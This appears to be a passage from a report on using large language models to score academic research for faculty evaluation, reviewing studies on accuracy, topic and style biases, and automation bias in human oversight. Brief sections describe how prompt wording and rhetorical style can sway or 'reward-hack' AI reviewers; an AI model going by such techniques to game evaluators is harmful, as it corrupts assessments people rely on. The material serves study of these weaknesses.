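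A separate group, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), tested LLMs against expert recommendations instead of REF results in *Large language models for post-publication research evaluation*. The recommendations came from H1 Connect, where biomedical researchers recommend articles to one another. LLMs were more than 80% accurate at separating 4,994 articles with at least three recommendations from 4,538 with none. They were less than 50% accurate at a harder task, identifying whether an expert had rated a recommended article good, very good or excellent. The three ratings were equally common, so random guessing would be 33% accurate.

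Even the easy task was easier than the one a department would face, because it left out articles with one or two recommendations, where the close calls would be. Articles with three or more recommendations also made up just over half of the pool. Suppose instead that only ten of a department's hundred articles are outstanding, and that an LLM correctly classifies 80% of the outstanding articles and 80% of the rest. It finds eight of the ten but also flags 18 of the other 90, so fewer than a third of the 26 articles it flags are outstanding.

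Most of these tests used models that newer ones have since replaced, and the results apply only to the versions tested. Newer models may do better. GPT-5 was consistently strong on both of Wu and colleagues' tasks, but Thelwall and Mohammadi found no clear advantage for reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering.

### What a correlation leaves uncertain

A tool's scores can correlate with experts' scores without agreeing with them. If a tool scored every article exactly one point above the experts, the correlation would be perfect and every score would be wrong. ChatGPT-4o showed a similar problem at Sheffield, where it rarely gave low scores. Working from full texts, it gave the same average score, 3.17, to an article that colleagues had placed on the lowest of four levels and to one they had placed on the highest. Thelwall and Mohammadi cite an earlier test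 on 15,000 biomedical articles that measured agreement directly and found a kappa of 0.059, where 0 means two raters agree only as often as chance would produce and 1 means they always agree.

Even when AI scores are used only to rank articles, a moderate correlation with expert scores gives a committee little information about a single article. Suppose expert scores follow a bell curve. Without an AI score, the committee can expect 95% of articles to have an expert score within 1.96 standard deviations of the average (the standard deviation measures how widely scores spread). If AI and expert scores correlate at r = 0.5, an article's AI score moves the best prediction of its expert score up or down. The 95% range around that prediction is narrower by a factor of √(1 − r²), which is √0.75 or about 0.87, so it shrinks only from ±1.96 to ±1.70 standard deviations.

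For example, if an article's AI score is one standard deviation above average, the best guess for its expert score is half a standard deviation above average. The 95% range for the expert score runs from 1.2 standard deviations below average to 2.2 above, so the experts could consider the article mediocre or one of the best in the pool.

| Correlation between AI and expert scores | 95% range around the prediction, in standard deviations | Reduction in the range |
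|---|---|---|
| 0 | ±1.96 | none |
| 0.3 | ±1.87 | 5% |
| 0.5 | ±1.70 | 13% |
| 0.7 | ±1.40 | 29% |
| 0.9 | ±0.85 | 56% |

The same correlation looks more useful for choosing between articles. If both sets of scores follow bell curves and correlate at 0.5, the AI ranks two randomly chosen articles in the same order as the experts two times out of three, compared with one time in two by chance. This could help a department decide which of several similar articles to read first, but a candidate could fairly object to a method that gets one comparison in three wrong.

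Experts' scores are unreliable, which can make a tool look worse than it is. Suppose two experts' scores for the same articles correlate at 0.5. A tool that measured quality perfectly would then correlate with one expert's scores at only about 0.71, the square root of 0.5, because of that expert's errors. A tool that correlates at 0.5 with the expert is therefore better than it looks, since the highest correlation it could be expected to reach is about 0.71 rather than 1.

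*Just Ask the Model* (Klotzbücher, Reinstein and colleagues, 2026) compares GPT-5 Pro with paid reviewers of economics and social science papers, treating the human ratings as a noisy reference instead of the correct answer. Both the reviewers and the model had to report how uncertain each rating was. A university needs at least two independent human scores for each article to tell how much of a disagreement between the tool and a reviewer is due to the tool.

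Human error can also make a tool look better than it is, because an LLM that learned from human writing may share the experts' prejudices and so agree with them when they are wrong. This risk applies to the Estonian trial too.

### From departments to individuals

A faculty committee usually compares people in the same department, and the large REF studies provide almost no evidence about how well an LLM does this. Every article from a department gets the same substitute score in these studies, so they can only test whether an LLM tends to rank articles from strong departments above those from weak ones.

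A defender of the tools could answer that nobody would judge a professor on one article, and random errors do cancel out over many. If the typical random error in an AI score is 0.5 points on the REF scale, the error in the average over 25 articles is 0.1, because random error shrinks with the square root of the number of articles.

But suppose the LLM also scores survey research 0.2 points too low. On a single article, this bias is small compared with the random error. Averaging the scores of 25 survey studies by the same author reduces the random error to 0.1 points but leaves the bias at 0.2, so the average looks precise but is predictably too low.

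An LLM may overrate work on some topics and underrate work on others. These errors can partly cancel out in a department's average, because its staff work on different topics. But a scholar often spends a whole career on one topic with one method, so the scores for all her articles may be biased in the same direction. A tool could therefore estimate a department's average quite well while being unfair to many of the people in it.

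### Better reviews are not better scores

The newest evidence for AI tools concerns written reviews more than scores, and it is much more favorable. The largest claims come from a Harvard comparison by Gary King and Steven Worthington, which used 134 human reviews of 124 papers submitted between 2019 and 2026. Times Higher Education reported in November 2026 that they used Anthropic's Claude Opus to write the matching AI reviews and a competitor's model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, to judge each pair. The AI reviews won every comparison and had the higher average rating in all seven areas judged, including methods, theory and the treatment of sources. The human reviews were a reasonable standard for comparison, since they came from a service that pays its reviewers well and editors had praised the reviewers' work.

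The evidence from human judges is more limited. The three former editors preferred the AI reviews in 26 of 30 judgments (87%). Even if those judgments had been independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 95%, and they were not independent, because the three editors read the same ten pairs. Musgrave, in *The Machine Starts*, called the paper provocative and interesting but thought it did not substantiate its main claims. When he had Claude review it using King and Worthington's own prompt, Claude recommended a major revision.

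Other studies appear to support the basic finding. Costello (2026), in *Prompt from new AI reviewer paper*, described a working paper in which 45 scientists spent 469 hours evaluating human and AI reviews of 82 papers, and GPT-5.2 performed at the level of expert reviewers. Geekweek's *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?* reported on a preprint about medical research that used an objective test. In 2008, researchers planted errors in three papers and sent them to 607 reviewers, who found 27% of the errors. When a team led by Ruslan Rust of the University of Southern California gave the same papers to 15 LLMs, the best found 96% of the errors and the worst found more than half.

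The gap overstates the difference in ability because nobody had asked the 2008 reviewers to list every error, and some probably stopped at the first one serious enough to justify rejection. Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, considered the comparison somewhat unfair because an LLM doesn't stop looking. Still, a flawed randomization procedure is an important error to miss, whatever the reason. A committee could reasonably use an LLM to look for such errors and then check each reported error itself.

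None of this establishes that an AI score is valid for a personnel decision. King and Worthington's judges decided which of two reviews of the same paper was better, not whether either review placed the paper correctly among other papers, as a score should. A review can offer as many useful suggestions for a brilliant paper as for an ordinary one. At Sheffield, ChatGPT-4o recommended additional analysis even for an article it had given the highest score.

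A low score stays in a promotion file, unlike advice on a draft, and its effect depends on the scores other candidates received. To establish that AI reviews help with promotion decisions, researchers would have to show that committees judge people better when they use the reviews.

An editor may also be more impressed by a long, orderly AI review than by a short one from a specialist who identified the single problem that matters. Langfeldt and colleagues saw ChatGPT write 800 words about a 180-word abstract, often repeating the same point. King and Worthington's study does not rule out this effect of length.

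### Repeated runs and reworded prompts

The label an article receives can depend on which run of the tool a department happens to use. At Sheffield, ChatGPT-4o scored one article thirty times from its full text. Its scores averaged 3.43, while colleagues had given the article a 2. The average and the reported spread fit 13 scores of 4 ("world leading" on the REF scale) and 17 scores of 3 ("internationally excellent").

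Averaging scores solves much of this problem. Thelwall and Mohammadi found that it brought them closer to the experts' scores with every model they tried. But scores can also vary too little to tell articles apart. Gemini, given the Sheffield articles as PDFs, gave a score of 3 in 95.2% of 1,740 runs.

A vendor can make a tool look more stable by lowering the model's temperature, a setting that controls how random its choice of words is. Wu and colleagues reasonably set it to zero in their experiment to make the results as reproducible as possible. But in a sales demonstration, getting the same answer each time to the same request proves little about stability, because changing the request can still change the score.

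*How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (2026) measured how changing the instructions affected AI ratings. Five LLMs rated the same 120 papers from ICLR, a machine-learning conference, under a standard prompt and a strict one. All five gave higher average ratings than the human reviewers under the standard prompt, but three fell below the human average under the strict one. A Gemini model's average fell from 7.7 to 6.5, against a human average of 4.8, but its rank correlation with the human ratings barely changed, from 0.45 to 0.46.

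Which prompt is better therefore depends on how the university will use the scores. The strict and standard prompts would have ranked articles about equally well with that model, but if the university sets a cut-off, the wording of the prompt also affects how many people fall below it. Two colleges at the same university could apply the same cut-off with different prompts and hold their faculty to different standards. Small changes in a question similarly altered Texas A&M's course counts.

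A prompt's wording can also favor a school of thought. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Favour Any Research Topics?*, cites a study he co-wrote on disputed areas of sociology, in which non-neutral prompts introduced a bias for or against particular approaches. Musgrave raises the same concern about journals, where a fixed prompt could lock in whatever views dominated a discipline when the editors adopted it.

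### Abstracts and full texts

*Can Smaller Large Language Models Evaluate Research Quality?* (2025) reports that ChatGPT's scores had matched expert judgment better when based on only the title and abstract than when based on the whole article. At Sheffield, the full text made no clear difference.

One innocent explanation is that an abstract states what an author considers most important, while LLMs can lose track of relevant passages in long documents. Another is that peer reviewers have already checked a published article, so its abstract may be a fair summary of results that hold up. But a score based only on the abstract cannot reflect anything the abstract omits. If two articles have equally impressive abstracts and one has a serious statistical mistake, the LLM cannot tell them apart.

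ChatGPT also did not allow enough for the parts of an article it had not seen. It criticized one Sheffield article for lacking detail about its sample, participants and data coding, although the full text included all three. A candidate could disprove such a criticism if she were shown it.

Giving an AI tool the full text of articles instead of only the abstracts can change how candidates rank, even if the tool's overall accuracy stays the same. In Thelwall's study of research topics, which used two downloadable models, full texts raised the average score from 2.46 to 2.61 with OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and from 2.69 to 2.94 with Google's Gemma 3 27B. With GPT-OSS-120B, machine-learning articles did relatively better when the model had only the abstract, while articles about food quality did relatively better with the full text.

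### Topic preferences

Thelwall's September 2026 study is the most direct test so far of whether LLMs give certain subjects higher scores. Both models scored 73,489 articles from 15 health and life science journals published by MDPI, five times per article for each type of input. Thelwall then split the articles into higher-scoring and lower-scoring halves and checked which words appeared more often in each. With thousands of words, some differences will arise by chance, so he applied a statistical correction for multiple tests.

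When GPT-OSS-120B did the scoring, "virus" appeared in 8.7% of the titles and abstracts in the higher-scoring half and 3.2% of those in the lower half. Mentions of genes, cells and mice were also associated with high scores. "Questionnaire" appeared in 1.8% of the higher half and 5.3% of the lower half, and mentions of hospitals, patients and students were also associated with low scores. The strongest association was with a feature of style, the word "we", which appeared in 55.5% of the higher half and 39.1% of the lower half.

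Some of these patterns may reflect differences in quality between journals. If *Viruses* is more selective than *Healthcare*, articles about viruses deserve higher scores on average. Thelwall therefore repeated the test within each journal, where quality should vary less by topic. "Patients" was associated with lower scores in six of the fifteen journals and "students" in three. The evidence of a preference for viruses looks weaker, since "viruses" was associated with higher scores in only two.

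The study had no expert scores for these articles, which limits what it can prove. REF experts also tended to give lower scores to education and qualitative research, so an LLM that does the same may be reproducing human opinion. That opinion may itself be biased, but comparing an LLM with the same experts can't show whether it is.

Thelwall avoids this difficulty by comparing the two models with each other. GPT-OSS-120B gave relatively higher scores to research on viruses, while Gemma 3 gave relatively higher scores to machine learning and randomized trials. If two models rank topics differently, at least one is biased, whatever the right ranking is. A university would still not know which model to distrust, and the comparison cannot test the many preferences the two models shared. Larger commercial models may differ from each other less than these two do.

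Thelwall warns that using such scores in hiring could lead universities to appoint more virus researchers and fewer survey researchers. Human committees have favorites too, and he cautions against exaggerating the added harm. But one committee's enthusiasm for surveys may offset another's dislike of them, whereas a single LLM used across a university would apply the same bias to every case. Scholars who learned of the bias might also abandon topics that the LLM scores lower.

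### Writing style

Kousha and Thelwall (2026), in *Which stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?*, studied the abstracts of 99,277 REF articles. They calculated how strongly ChatGPT's scores and human scores each rose with features such as abstract length, sentence length and syllables per word. In many fields, length and complexity were more strongly associated with ChatGPT's scores than with human scores.

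In a sample of 500 Clinical Medicine articles, sentence length correlated at 0.306 with ChatGPT's scores and at 0.150 with human scores. Among 9,602 articles in the same field, the correlations were 0.266 and 0.039. Part of the gap in the larger set is expected because its human scores are departmental averages, which weaken any correlation. The smaller sample avoids this problem, but its human scores are Thelwall's own. ChatGPT's scores correlated more strongly with sentence length than the human scores did in all six health and life science fields and in both sets of data, so neither weakness is likely to explain the whole pattern.

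Kousha and Thelwall did not test cause and effect. Difficult research may need longer sentences. A controlled test would involve rewriting an abstract in plainer language and scoring both versions. If the plain version scored lower, faculty who write clearly, or who keep sentences short because English is not their first language, would have a legitimate complaint.

Word choice raises a similar problem. In Thelwall's study of topics, the word "novel" appeared in 12.0% of higher-scoring titles and abstracts and 6.1% of lower-scoring ones. Because an author can call almost anything novel, *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?* (2026) treats such claims as evidence of how authors describe their research, not of whether it is original. More generally, an author can write a text to sway the model that scores it.

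### Names, institutions and countries

The cleanest test for bias against a person is to submit the same work twice, changing only the author's name, gender or employer. The REF studies couldn't test for this bias because they gave the LLM no names. Langfeldt and colleagues went further and removed all author and journal information from their PDFs.

The research provides only limited evidence about discrimination. *Does ChatGPT score research quality differently by gender?* (2026) compares ChatGPT's rankings of 89,744 REF articles according to the first author's gender, but the scores came from titles and abstracts, which don't include authors' names. Any gender gap would therefore have to come from differences in topic, method or style, or from flaws in the departmental averages. The study could not show whether a woman's name at the top of a dossier would change ChatGPT's score.

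Kousha and Thelwall cite research on other tasks in which telling LLMs the nationality or credibility of a source influenced them. A promotion dossier normally gives the candidate's name, education and past employers on the first page. A university can remove these details from an article, but it would struggle to remove them from a CV, because education and employment history are essential parts of one. Good results on anonymous abstracts therefore don't establish that a tool is fair when it reads a full dossier.

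A country can also influence a score through the text itself. In *Research evaluation with ChatGPT* (Thelwall and Kurt, 2025), ChatGPT scored 117,650 articles from 26 fields and tended to give higher scores to those from large Western countries. Some of that difference may be deserved, because richer countries fund more research. In Thelwall's topic study, GPT-OSS-120B gave below-average scores to abstracts that mentioned Romania or Saudi Arabia. It also scored abstracts that mentioned China more favorably than Gemma 3 did, and Thelwall could not tell which model was at fault. A scholar who studies patients in Romania has to name the country, even if doing so lowers her score.

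### Work outside the tests

Nearly all of this evidence concerns journal articles with ordinary abstracts. Kousha and Thelwall excluded books and chapters, along with the 10% of articles in each field that had the shortest abstracts. The Sheffield study left out book chapters because they had no abstracts, and conference papers because their formulas did not convert properly to plain text. These exclusions were reasonable for the research, but they mean the results do not cover a historian's monograph or much of a computer scientist's best work.

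The evidence applies even less to creative work. The near-zero result for Art and Design came from a program that predates LLMs, so it doesn't prove that an LLM would fail there. But an exhibition or a performance has no text that can represent it as an abstract represents an article. An LLM would have to score a description, probably one written by the artist.

Some studies have tested AI scores for documents other than articles, but not for individual careers. ChatGPT's scores for impact case studies, in which universities describe the benefits of their research to society, had weak to moderate positive correlations with departmental averages. *Can ChatGPT evaluate research environments?* (2025) tests statements about a unit's culture, facilities and income. Both kinds of document describe collective achievements, so they are of little use for judging one person's service.

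None of these studies scored teaching or evaluated whole careers. An LLM's moderate success at ranking articles doesn't show how well it would judge a syllabus, a classroom visit or five years of student comments. To evaluate a career, a tool would have to weigh a strong book against weak teaching, or determine whether three years without publications reflect a lack of ideas or a long experiment.

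Companies may promote their scores for use in hiring and promotion decisions. The Scientist's *AI Assistant Tool QED Scores bioRxiv Preprint Quality* describes a score that Oded Rechavi, a biologist at Tel Aviv University, and his team have calculated for 57,455 biology preprints. Hiring and promotion committees usually disregard preprints, which Rechavi hopes to address. Preprints with higher scores tended to be published later in higher-ranking journals, although some with low scores also appeared in high-ranking journals. Pedro Beltrao, a biologist at ETH Zürich with no connection to the company behind QED, thought the score might be an interesting indicator of a paper's quality but said that nobody should use it to evaluate scientific careers.

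## Experiments on whether human reviewers correct AI errors

Texas A&M answered doubts about its AI course searches by saying that people would make the decisions. Many institutions say the same about their own tools. Human review protects faculty only if the reviewers notice when a tool is wrong. Researchers can test this by giving reviewers bad advice on purpose and counting how often they reject it.

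### Earlier research

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of error from research on automation bias, which began in aviation. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. In a commission error, the person accepts a wrong output without checking it. A tenure committee would make an omission error if it overlooked a book that an AI summary had left out, and a commission error if it repeated the summary's false claim that the candidate had stopped publishing.

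Later studies examined clinicians. According to Rosbach and colleagues, an older review found that clinicians abandoned a correct judgment in 6–11% of cases because the software gave wrong advice. Another found that wrong advice made an incorrect clinical judgment 26% more likely.

US courts use risk scores to predict whether a defendant will commit another crime. In experiments by Ben Green and Yiling Chen (cited in Green 2021), members of the public who saw such a score still made less accurate predictions than the score alone. They were also poor at judging how accurate the score was.

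### Harsh grades in Greece

Rigissa Megalokonomou, an economist at Monash University, told PsyPost that the standard reassurance about AI is "don't worry, a human will check its work". She and her colleagues Sofoklis Goulas and Panagiotis Sotirakopoulos tested that claim on more than 1,300 teachers in Greece. Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans* explains that the researchers showed teachers student work with an unfairly harsh grade. They told some teachers that an AI system had given the grade and others that a fellow teacher had.

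Silicon Canals reports that teachers could find the correct grade with one subtraction from a list of five ticks and crosses. Yet when a harsh grade was labeled as a colleague's, the teachers' own grades were still off by an average of 1.384 points. The Educator's *AI-generated grades less likely to be challenged by teachers* reports that the gap was 22% larger when the harsh grade was labeled as AI-generated, which would be about 1.7 points.

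Most of the error therefore came from anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first figure one sees, whoever supplied it. The AI label added about 0.3 points. A department that shows reviewers a colleague's rating before they give their own already has much of this problem without AI.

Each teacher graded one labelled exercise, in a survey that took the median teacher 7.2 minutes. Teachers might take more care with real grading. But judging a monograph is much harder than subtracting, so a committee would find a wrong score harder to recognize.

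### Biased advice in hiring

In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people recruited online screened résumés for 16 occupations. In each round, they had four minutes to choose three of five candidates for an interview. Four candidates were qualified, two of them white and two Black, Asian or Hispanic, and the fifth was plainly unqualified. The researchers had checked beforehand that the four qualified candidates' résumés were about equally strong. Participants first chose without advice, then with simulated AI recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased.

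Without AI advice, participants choosing candidates for high-status jobs picked a white majority 49% of the time. They did so 90% of the time when the AI recommended only white candidates, and 9% of the time when it recommended only nonwhite candidates. Participants also followed the AI when its bias was moderate, set to match the preferences of real language models. For high-status jobs, this AI favored white candidates about 74% of the time, and participants did so 75% of the time.

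The AI's recommendations influenced even participants who called them poor. These participants were 44.6% less likely to favor white candidates for high-status jobs when the AI recommended only non-white candidates. A reviewer's assurance that she saw the AI score but did not rely on it is therefore weak evidence that the score had no effect.

The participants had no real job to fill, and Wilson and colleagues had to discard 429 rounds because of an error in how often the AI recommended each group. Because the résumés were equal, following the AI's recommendation was a reasonable way to choose between two candidates, and nobody looking at a single round could call it a mistake. The discrimination appears only across many rounds. In the same way, a dean who reviews one file at a time can't see that a tool scores survey researchers too low. The university has to look for that bias in the tool's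 scores for many people.

Professionals followed AI advice much less in a European Commission experiment reported in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues. The researchers recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, with no AI, with a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, or with an AI that used both and strongly favored men. The applicants were real people who had done an arithmetic task or played a game about repaying a loan. The professionals' pay depended on how well an applicant they chose had done.

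Even when the AI graded one applicant much higher, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by following the AI every time. The researchers had told the professionals that relying on the discriminatory AI might lead them to discriminate, but they were no more likely to follow the fair one.

This weak influence still changed who was chosen. Without AI, the professionals slightly favored women. With the discriminatory AI, they favored men. The fair AI removed the gender gap but not the bias over nationality. Reviewers who often disagree with a tool can therefore still pass on its bias.

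It is hard to say why people followed the AI so much more closely in the American experiment. The European participants were professionals, their pay depended on the results, and the applicants they reviewed differed in age, education and other visible ways. Any of these could have given them more reason to use their own judgment.

### Pathologists and the weight of advice

Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumor cells in 20 images, a task within their specialty. The experts first worked alone and then, after a two-week break, repeated the task with an AI's estimate. They had limited time for half of the images.

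The AI made the experts more accurate overall. But about 7% of the time, an expert who had been right without the AI gave a wrong answer after seeing its bad advice. Time pressure made these errors larger but not more common.

Researchers often measure the effect of advice with a ratio called the weight of advice:

weight = (final judgment − initial judgment) / (advice − initial judgment)

The weight a person gives to advice is the fraction of the distance they move from their first estimate toward it, from 0 if they ignore the advice to 1 if they adopt it. If a reviewer gives an article a 2, sees an AI score of 4 and settles on 2.6, she has moved 0.6 of the 2 points, a weight of 0.3. Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which people gave advice a weight of about 0.3 on average, and a study in which family doctors gave AI cancer-risk assessments a weight of about 0.54. In their own experiment,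 they used a related statistical model and found that the AI's estimate had nearly as much influence as the expert's first one.

A reviewer can sensibly give equal weight to advice and her own judgment if the advice is as accurate as she is and its errors are independent of hers. That is too much weight for an AI score that correlates only weakly with quality.

### A trial of rules at a conference

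Peer review is closer to faculty evaluation, but the largest recent trial there tested rules about AI use rather than AI advice. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial conducted with ICML, a machine-learning conference that received 24,661 papers. The trial randomly assigned a subset of papers and reviewers to one of two policies. One policy banned LLMs, while the other let reviewers use them to understand papers and polish their own writing, but not to judge the work.

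The policy made almost no difference to decisions. Conference organizers accepted 27.0% of papers under one policy and 26.5% under the other, and average scores differed by 0.01. Reviews under the permissive policy were 5.5–7% longer, and the senior reviewers who oversaw them rated them slightly higher.

This doesn't show that AI advice is harmless, since neither policy allowed reviewers to ask for it. Many reviewers also broke the rules. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 22.5% under the ban admitted using an LLM, and 36.5% under the permissive policy admitted a forbidden use. Those who broke the rules often blamed their workload or uncertainty about what was allowed. A university that tells committee members to form their own opinions without AI should expect some of them to use it anyway.

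### Green's critique and the replies to it

Green surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that the evidence suggests people cannot do what these policies ask, which is to recognize when an algorithm is wrong and override it. Under such a policy, an agency can adopt a faulty or controversial tool and point to the human reviewer as the safeguard. This makes the tool look acceptable without fixing it, and helps vendors and agencies avoid responsibility for harm.

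A vendor might concede that its software underrates qualitative research but say that a committee always makes the final decision. The university might then skip the test for bias. If the committee members follow the scores anyway, the promise of oversight will have left the university worse off, because without it the university might have insisted on a better tool.

Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one at all and to produce empirical evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then review and approve the justification through a democratic process. At a university, the nearest equivalent would be a faculty senate vote.

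People also make serious errors without AI. *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review* (2026) cites an experiment at the 2021 NeurIPS conference in which two separate committees reviewed the same 882 papers and differed substantially over which to accept. Kim and colleagues describe an experiment in which only one of 79 human reviews caught a flaw that researchers had inserted. Reviewers also favor authors from prestigious institutions, according to research cited in *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025). Graders show a similar bias, the halo effect, in which their earlier experience of a student affects later grades. A committee that has worked with a candidate for six years is also susceptible to it.

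AI can also improve human judgment, as it did for the pathologists. In a randomized trial at ICLR, LLMs commented on reviews that people had written. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) reports that 27% of reviewers updated their reviews, which became longer and more informative. People and AI may notice different problems. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes a survey at another conference in which reviewers said that AI reviews raised points a person would have trouble catching but missed points a person would probably have caught.

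These replies are good reasons not to treat unaided committees as the ideal. They are weaker against Green's main objection, which is to using oversight as a substitute for evidence that a tool works. The pathologists benefited from an AI that was accurate enough to help them, so their results don't justify using an untested tool. Reviewers who accept useful comments on their writing may also still fail to reject a wrong score.

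### Judging before seeing the AI score

A reviewer who records her judgment before seeing the AI's score cannot be anchored by it. Her rating also stays independent of the AI's, so averaging the two can cancel some random error. Averaging loses much of that benefit when one rater sees the other's score first.

The ICLR trial is encouraging because reviewers wrote their reviews before the AI commented. But it did not compare this order with the reverse, so it can't show how much the order contributed. The pathologists also judged alone first, two weeks before they saw the AI's estimate, and they still gave the estimate considerable weight. So judging first may not prevent a reviewer from deferring to the AI later, but it does leave a record of her initial view, so others can ask why she changed her mind.

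This requires reviewers to read everything, which removes much of the time saving. But the AI can flag disagreements that deserve another reading, as the Sheffield study suggested for articles. *Assessing instructor-AI cooperation for grading essay-type questions in an introductory sociology course* (2025) proposes the same use for student essays.

### Showing reasons and uncertainty

Explaining an AI tool's advice may not be enough to help reviewers correct its errors. Gaudeul and colleagues showed the professionals how each characteristic had affected an applicant's grade, and the discriminatory AI still changed their choices. All the professionals who received AI advice saw these explanations, so the experiment did not test whether they would have done worse without them. Wilson and colleagues cite other research in which explanations sometimes reduced overreliance on AI, depending on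 the type of explanation and the difficulty of the task. *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading*, a trial registration in the AEA RCT Registry, said in 2025 that little was known about how explanations affect teachers.

For a faculty committee, the most useful reason an AI tool can give for its evaluation is probably one that a reader can check quickly. If the tool's reason is "The article does not describe its sample (see page 7)," the reader can turn to that page and may find that the AI is wrong. A comment such as "The contribution is incremental" gives the reader nothing to look up.

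Neither hiring experiment tested whether showing uncertainty helps. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) suggests giving users accurate expectations of how a system performs. A score of "2.9, with expert scores likely to fall between 2 and 3.8" would do this better than "2.9" alone, if the range came from a test on similar work.

### Time and effort for each case

Green told the Financial Times that people who oversee algorithms often have tight schedules and many cases, according to the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025). Rosbach and colleagues found that people relied more on AI under time pressure, but they note that earlier results were mixed, with people in one study relying less on automation when time was short.

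Extra time helps only if reviewers use it to check the AI's output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by AI and were less likely to correct a wrong label when doing so took extra effort. A university would create the same problem with a form that lets a dean accept an AI rating with one click but requires a two-page memo to reject it.

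### Training and experience

Wilson and colleagues had some participants take an implicit association test, which measures unconscious associations between groups and traits, before they screened résumés. Choices that went against racial stereotypes rose by up to 13%. But this was a trend, and none of the direct comparisons between groups was statistically significant, so the figure doesn't justify buying bias training.

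Teaching people about AI in general may not help either. *The harsh verdict gets a pass* cites a preprint by Puppart and Aru in which a short course in AI literacy did not reduce overreliance.

Experience in the task itself seems to have helped more, but not consistently. More experienced pathologists relied less on the AI, while previous hiring experience made no clear difference in the résumé experiment. Pathologists may have learned what a correct estimate looks like, whereas managers rarely find out how the people they rejected would have done. Gaudeul and colleagues' participants complained about this lack of feedback, and the EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance. Tenure committees have the same problem, because unsuccessful candidates leave. Practice cases with known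 errors could provide some of this feedback.

### Freedom to override and reasons for agreeing

None of these experiments penalized people for overriding the AI, so they probably understate the pressure on an employee whose superiors want the tool used. Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed 13 of the European professionals. Participants said they saw themselves as representing their employer, were unwilling to challenge its guidelines, and wanted clearer guidance about when to override the AI. Houston's principals had an even stronger reason to go along with the scores, because the district judged them partly on removing teachers it rated ineffective.

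Letting reviewers override the AI without limits also carries a risk. The European professionals' own preferences affected their choices just as much with AI as without it, so an override may correct an error or may reflect the reviewer's prejudice. A university could protect reviewers from penalties for overriding the AI and still check whether their overrides favor certain groups or fields.

Universities often ask for a written explanation only when a reviewer rejects the tool's recommendation, which makes agreeing easier. Requiring an explanation in both cases would remove that difference, and a reviewer who had to cite evidence from the dossier might find that it contradicts the score. This argument is plausible but has little direct evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says only that automation bias appears to vary with accountability, among other factors. The requirement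 could also become a formality, particularly if busy reviewers ask an LLM to write the explanation.

### What an override rate means

A university may try to check its oversight by counting how often reviewers override the tool. A low rate could mean that the tool is nearly always right, or that nobody is paying attention. Consider two hypothetical colleges that each review 1,000 AI recommendations:

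| | College A | College B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 40 | 200 |
| Wrong recommendations that reviewers correct | 30 | 30 |
| Correct recommendations that reviewers override | 10 | 10 |
| Override rate | 4% | 4% |
| Wrong results after review | 20 | 180 |

Reviewers in College A catch 75% of the AI's errors and those in College B catch 15%, but their override rates are identical, so the rate doesn't show how many errors reviewers catch. A high override rate is not good evidence of effective oversight either, since the European professionals often overrode the AI and earned no more than colleagues who worked without it.

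Testing reviewers on cases with known errors can reveal the difference between the two colleges. Suppose each college adds 20 deliberate errors to a set of closed cases without telling reviewers where they are. If reviewers catch 75% of errors in College A and 15% in College B, they would find about 15 and 3 respectively, a difference too large to attribute to chance. The set also needs correct recommendations, because a reviewer who rejected every recommendation would catch every error.

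The planted errors should resemble ones that matter in real files. An AI summary might omit a book, credit the candidate with a namesake's article or treat a year of parental leave as a year without work. In each case there is a clear correct answer, which judgments of quality often lack. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) explains that automation bias is hard to prove when people dispute what the unbiased outcome would have been.

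A university can measure how much an AI score influences reviewers without knowing the correct score. It could give two randomly chosen groups of reviewers the same article, showing one group an AI score of 2.2 and the other 3.2. If the groups' average ratings differ by 0.5 points, the one-point difference in the displayed score moved ratings by half a point, so the displayed score has a weight of 0.5. Whether that is too much depends on how accurate the tool's real scores are. The university should tell reviewers afterwards that it altered the scores, and keep the ratings out of anyone's file.

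### From experiments to tenure committees

None of these experiments tested AI advice on a tenure committee. Unlike the participants, such a committee may have months to work, has letters from outside experts, and has members who can correct one another. A specialist who has read the candidate's book can recognize a poor summary of it. The pathology results suggest that her experience would reduce her reliance on the tool, though probably not to zero.

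Discussion helps only if at least one committee member has formed an independent view. If all seven members read the same AI summary before the dossier, they may share the same mistaken impression, and their agreement will look more convincing than it should. Many members also work outside the candidate's specialty. If the candidate is the department's only medievalist, for example, none of her colleagues there may be able to dispute the AI's account of her work.

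The experiments probably apply more directly to deans and provosts, who, like the résumé screeners, have little time and few ways to check a recommendation. A dean who reads the department's report before seeing any AI score can at least compare the score with a specialist's independent judgment, unless the specialist saw the score first.

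## What surveys and university policies show about current practice

The main surveys of AI on campus show that some universities already use AI to score research, that many academics object, and that some professors use it to review other people's work. The surveys did not measure how many universities use it to evaluate faculty. Universities that have published rules disagree about how much help a reviewer may take from AI.

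### Surveys of American faculty

In December 2024 the AAUP invited 5,000 randomly chosen members to take an online survey about AI and other educational technology, and about 500 answered. Of these, 71% said administrators overwhelmingly led AI decisions and projects. Ninety percent said their institution had started AI initiatives, but the AAUP concluded that clear policies had not followed.

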